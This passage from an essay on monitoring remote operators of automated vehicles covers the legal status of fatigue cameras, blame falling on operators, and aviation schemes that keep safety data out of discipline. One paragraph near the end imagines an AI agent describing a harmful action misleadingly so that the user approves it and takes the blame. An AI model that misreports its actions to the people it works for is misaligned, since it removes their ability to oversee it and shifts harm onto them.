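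The same year, a federal judge let a lorry driver sue Samsara, the maker of a camera in his cab, for scanning his face. It is unclear whether the Illinois law covers a camera that measures a face without identifying the person. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that it doesn't cover face measurements that can't identify anyone, but that court's rulings aren't binding in Illinois. Illinois also amended the law in 2024 so that repeated scans of one person count as a single violation. Without that change, an operator whose camera scanned her face on 200 shifts might have claimed at least $200,000.

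### A fatigue camera on a remote operator

Suppose a company in the EU employs people to assist driverless shuttles remotely and mounts a camera above each screen. The software measures how much of each minute the operator's eyes are mostly closed. The same camera can be lawful or unlawful depending on what the company does with it:

| What the company does | Likely status | What would change the answer |
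|---|---|---|
| Alerts the operator and a supervisor when the eyes stay closed too long | Allowed, after a risk assessment and notice to staff | Secrecy, or keeping the data indefinitely |
| Labels operators "bored" or "disengaged" | Doubtful, and possibly banned | Reporting only eye closure and gaze direction |
| Detects frustration in order to rate staff | Banned | Nothing, short of dropping it |
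| Streams each operator's face to a supervisor all shift | Doubtful | Opening the feed only after an alert |
| Uses months of fatigue scores to decide whom to dismiss | Very doubtful | Deleting scores quickly and keeping them out of personnel files |

In Illinois the company would be wise to get a written release and publish a deletion schedule, whatever the courts decide about cameras that don't identify people.

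Saving only short clips greatly reduces the intrusion. The gaze detector in the earlier example raised about four alarms an hour, or 33 in an eight-hour shift. If the system saves 30 seconds for each one, the supervisor has about 16 minutes of video instead of 480. Optional random checks can add a few minutes.

Even with these limits, alarm records may reveal health problems, such as a sleep disorder in an operator who sets off the alarm every afternoon. The GDPR gives health data extra protection, so the company should send a persistent pattern to an occupational doctor and not to the operator's manager. The AI Act also treats software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, and from December 2027 an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using it.

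The consequences of an alert may matter more to operators than the other effects of being supervised. If they lose pay when an alert leads to a break, they have good reason to find ways around the camera, as some Tesla drivers do.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that built it. This person is usually the operator, who was the last human to touch the controls.

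One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the plane. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts focused on these and gave less weight to how automation had left the crew with little practice at flying by hand. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

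A camera that faces the operator could easily make this worse. It records the operator's yawns and glances but not the meeting at which managers decided to put one person in the car instead of two. The video is also more vivid than a staffing plan.

Lorry drivers' experience in court is more encouraging. Lawyers in the ATRI survey estimated that video from driver-facing cameras helped to exonerate the driver in 49 percent of cases and proved negligence in 39 percent, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *How Driver-Facing Cameras Can Help or Hinder Legal Cases and Insurance Claims*. Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* puts exoneration at 52 percent for insurance claims. The people who gave these estimates included defence lawyers, and the figures leave out drivers who lost their jobs without a court case. Video from road-facing cameras helped drivers more often,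 exonerating them 63 percent of the time and supporting negligence 36 percent. To protect operators from unfair blame, a record of what the machine did and what the operator could see is more useful than a recording of the operator's face.

Live supervision can protect operators from taking all the blame for an accident when a second person knew about the problem. At Washington National, the controller's remark that he was "a little overwhelmed" is strong evidence that the collision was not simply his mistake, because he had told his supervisor about the overload and nothing changed. A company that receives a fatigue alert and leaves the operator on shift will also struggle to put all the blame on the operator. This gives companies a reason to avoid live supervision, so the protection depends on regulators or contracts that require it.

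Blame can also shift from the operator to the supervisor and stop there. The supervisor in the earlier example, who had 16 operators and about 520 alarms in a shift, could not have examined every alarm, but a log would still show that the supervisor had received the one that mattered. To prevent this, the company has to record people's lapses and the conditions it created, including shift length, the number of operators per supervisor and the alarm rate, along with the name of whoever set them. An investigator could then see whether anyone in that job would have missed the alarm.

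People who use AI agents on their own have no supervisor to share the blame. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents currently falls almost entirely on users, who seldom have the tools to do it well. An approval log will show that the user approved a harmful action, even if the agent sent 300 requests that day and described that one misleadingly.

### Safety data and discipline

The greatest risk to operators is that a company will collect data for safety and then use it to punish them. US rail law bans the use of cab recordings for retaliation. SMART, a rail union, argued that this ban covered discipline for rule violations found on the recordings, but the Federal Railroad Administration disagreed. The agency's rule lets a railway use recordings to investigate violations of the railway's operating rules.

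Aviation has gone further in separating safety reporting from punishment. Since 1976, US pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes the names. The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. When it learns of a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty if the person filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person has had a clean record for the past five years.

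Flight-data programmes apply the same idea to recordings. Airlines routinely analyse data from ordinary flights to find problems such as approaches that were too fast. Under a 2001 rule, the FAA won't use data from an approved programme against the airline or its crews unless the data show a crime or a deliberate act. Within the airline, an agreement with the pilots' union usually allows only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot chosen by the union, to identify the crew of a flight. The gatekeeper can phone the crew and ask what happened, while managers see only the trends.

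The railway and aviation approaches suit different failures. Punishment can deter an operator from bringing a phone to work, but not from complacency or fatigue, which people don't choose, and it gives them a reason to hide both. The engineers' union feared that cameras would undermine the Federal Railroad Administration's confidential scheme for reporting near-accidents, because managers who can watch video may see less need for reports. The agency had no evidence that this had happened, and the union offered none.

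Live supervision can't copy the gatekeeper directly because a supervisor has to know whom to call, but the name needs to be visible only during the shift. Afterwards the system could remove it from the stored alerts and let only a gatekeeper restore it. The gatekeeper would do so only for a deliberate breach or for an operator who ignored repeated calls. A tired operator would get a break without an entry in a personnel file, but one who watched television at the wheel would be named. A gatekeeper may shield a colleague who has become dangerous, so someone outside the company should review a sample of the decisions to withhold names.

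Pilots accept voice and flight-data recorders, partly because federal law limits what the authorities may release or use from them. The NTSB has recommended video recorders in airliner cockpits since 2000, but the FAA has not required them, and pilots' unions still oppose them despite such protections. An employer that wants to film its operators should expect to negotiate limits on the release and use of the footage before installing cameras.
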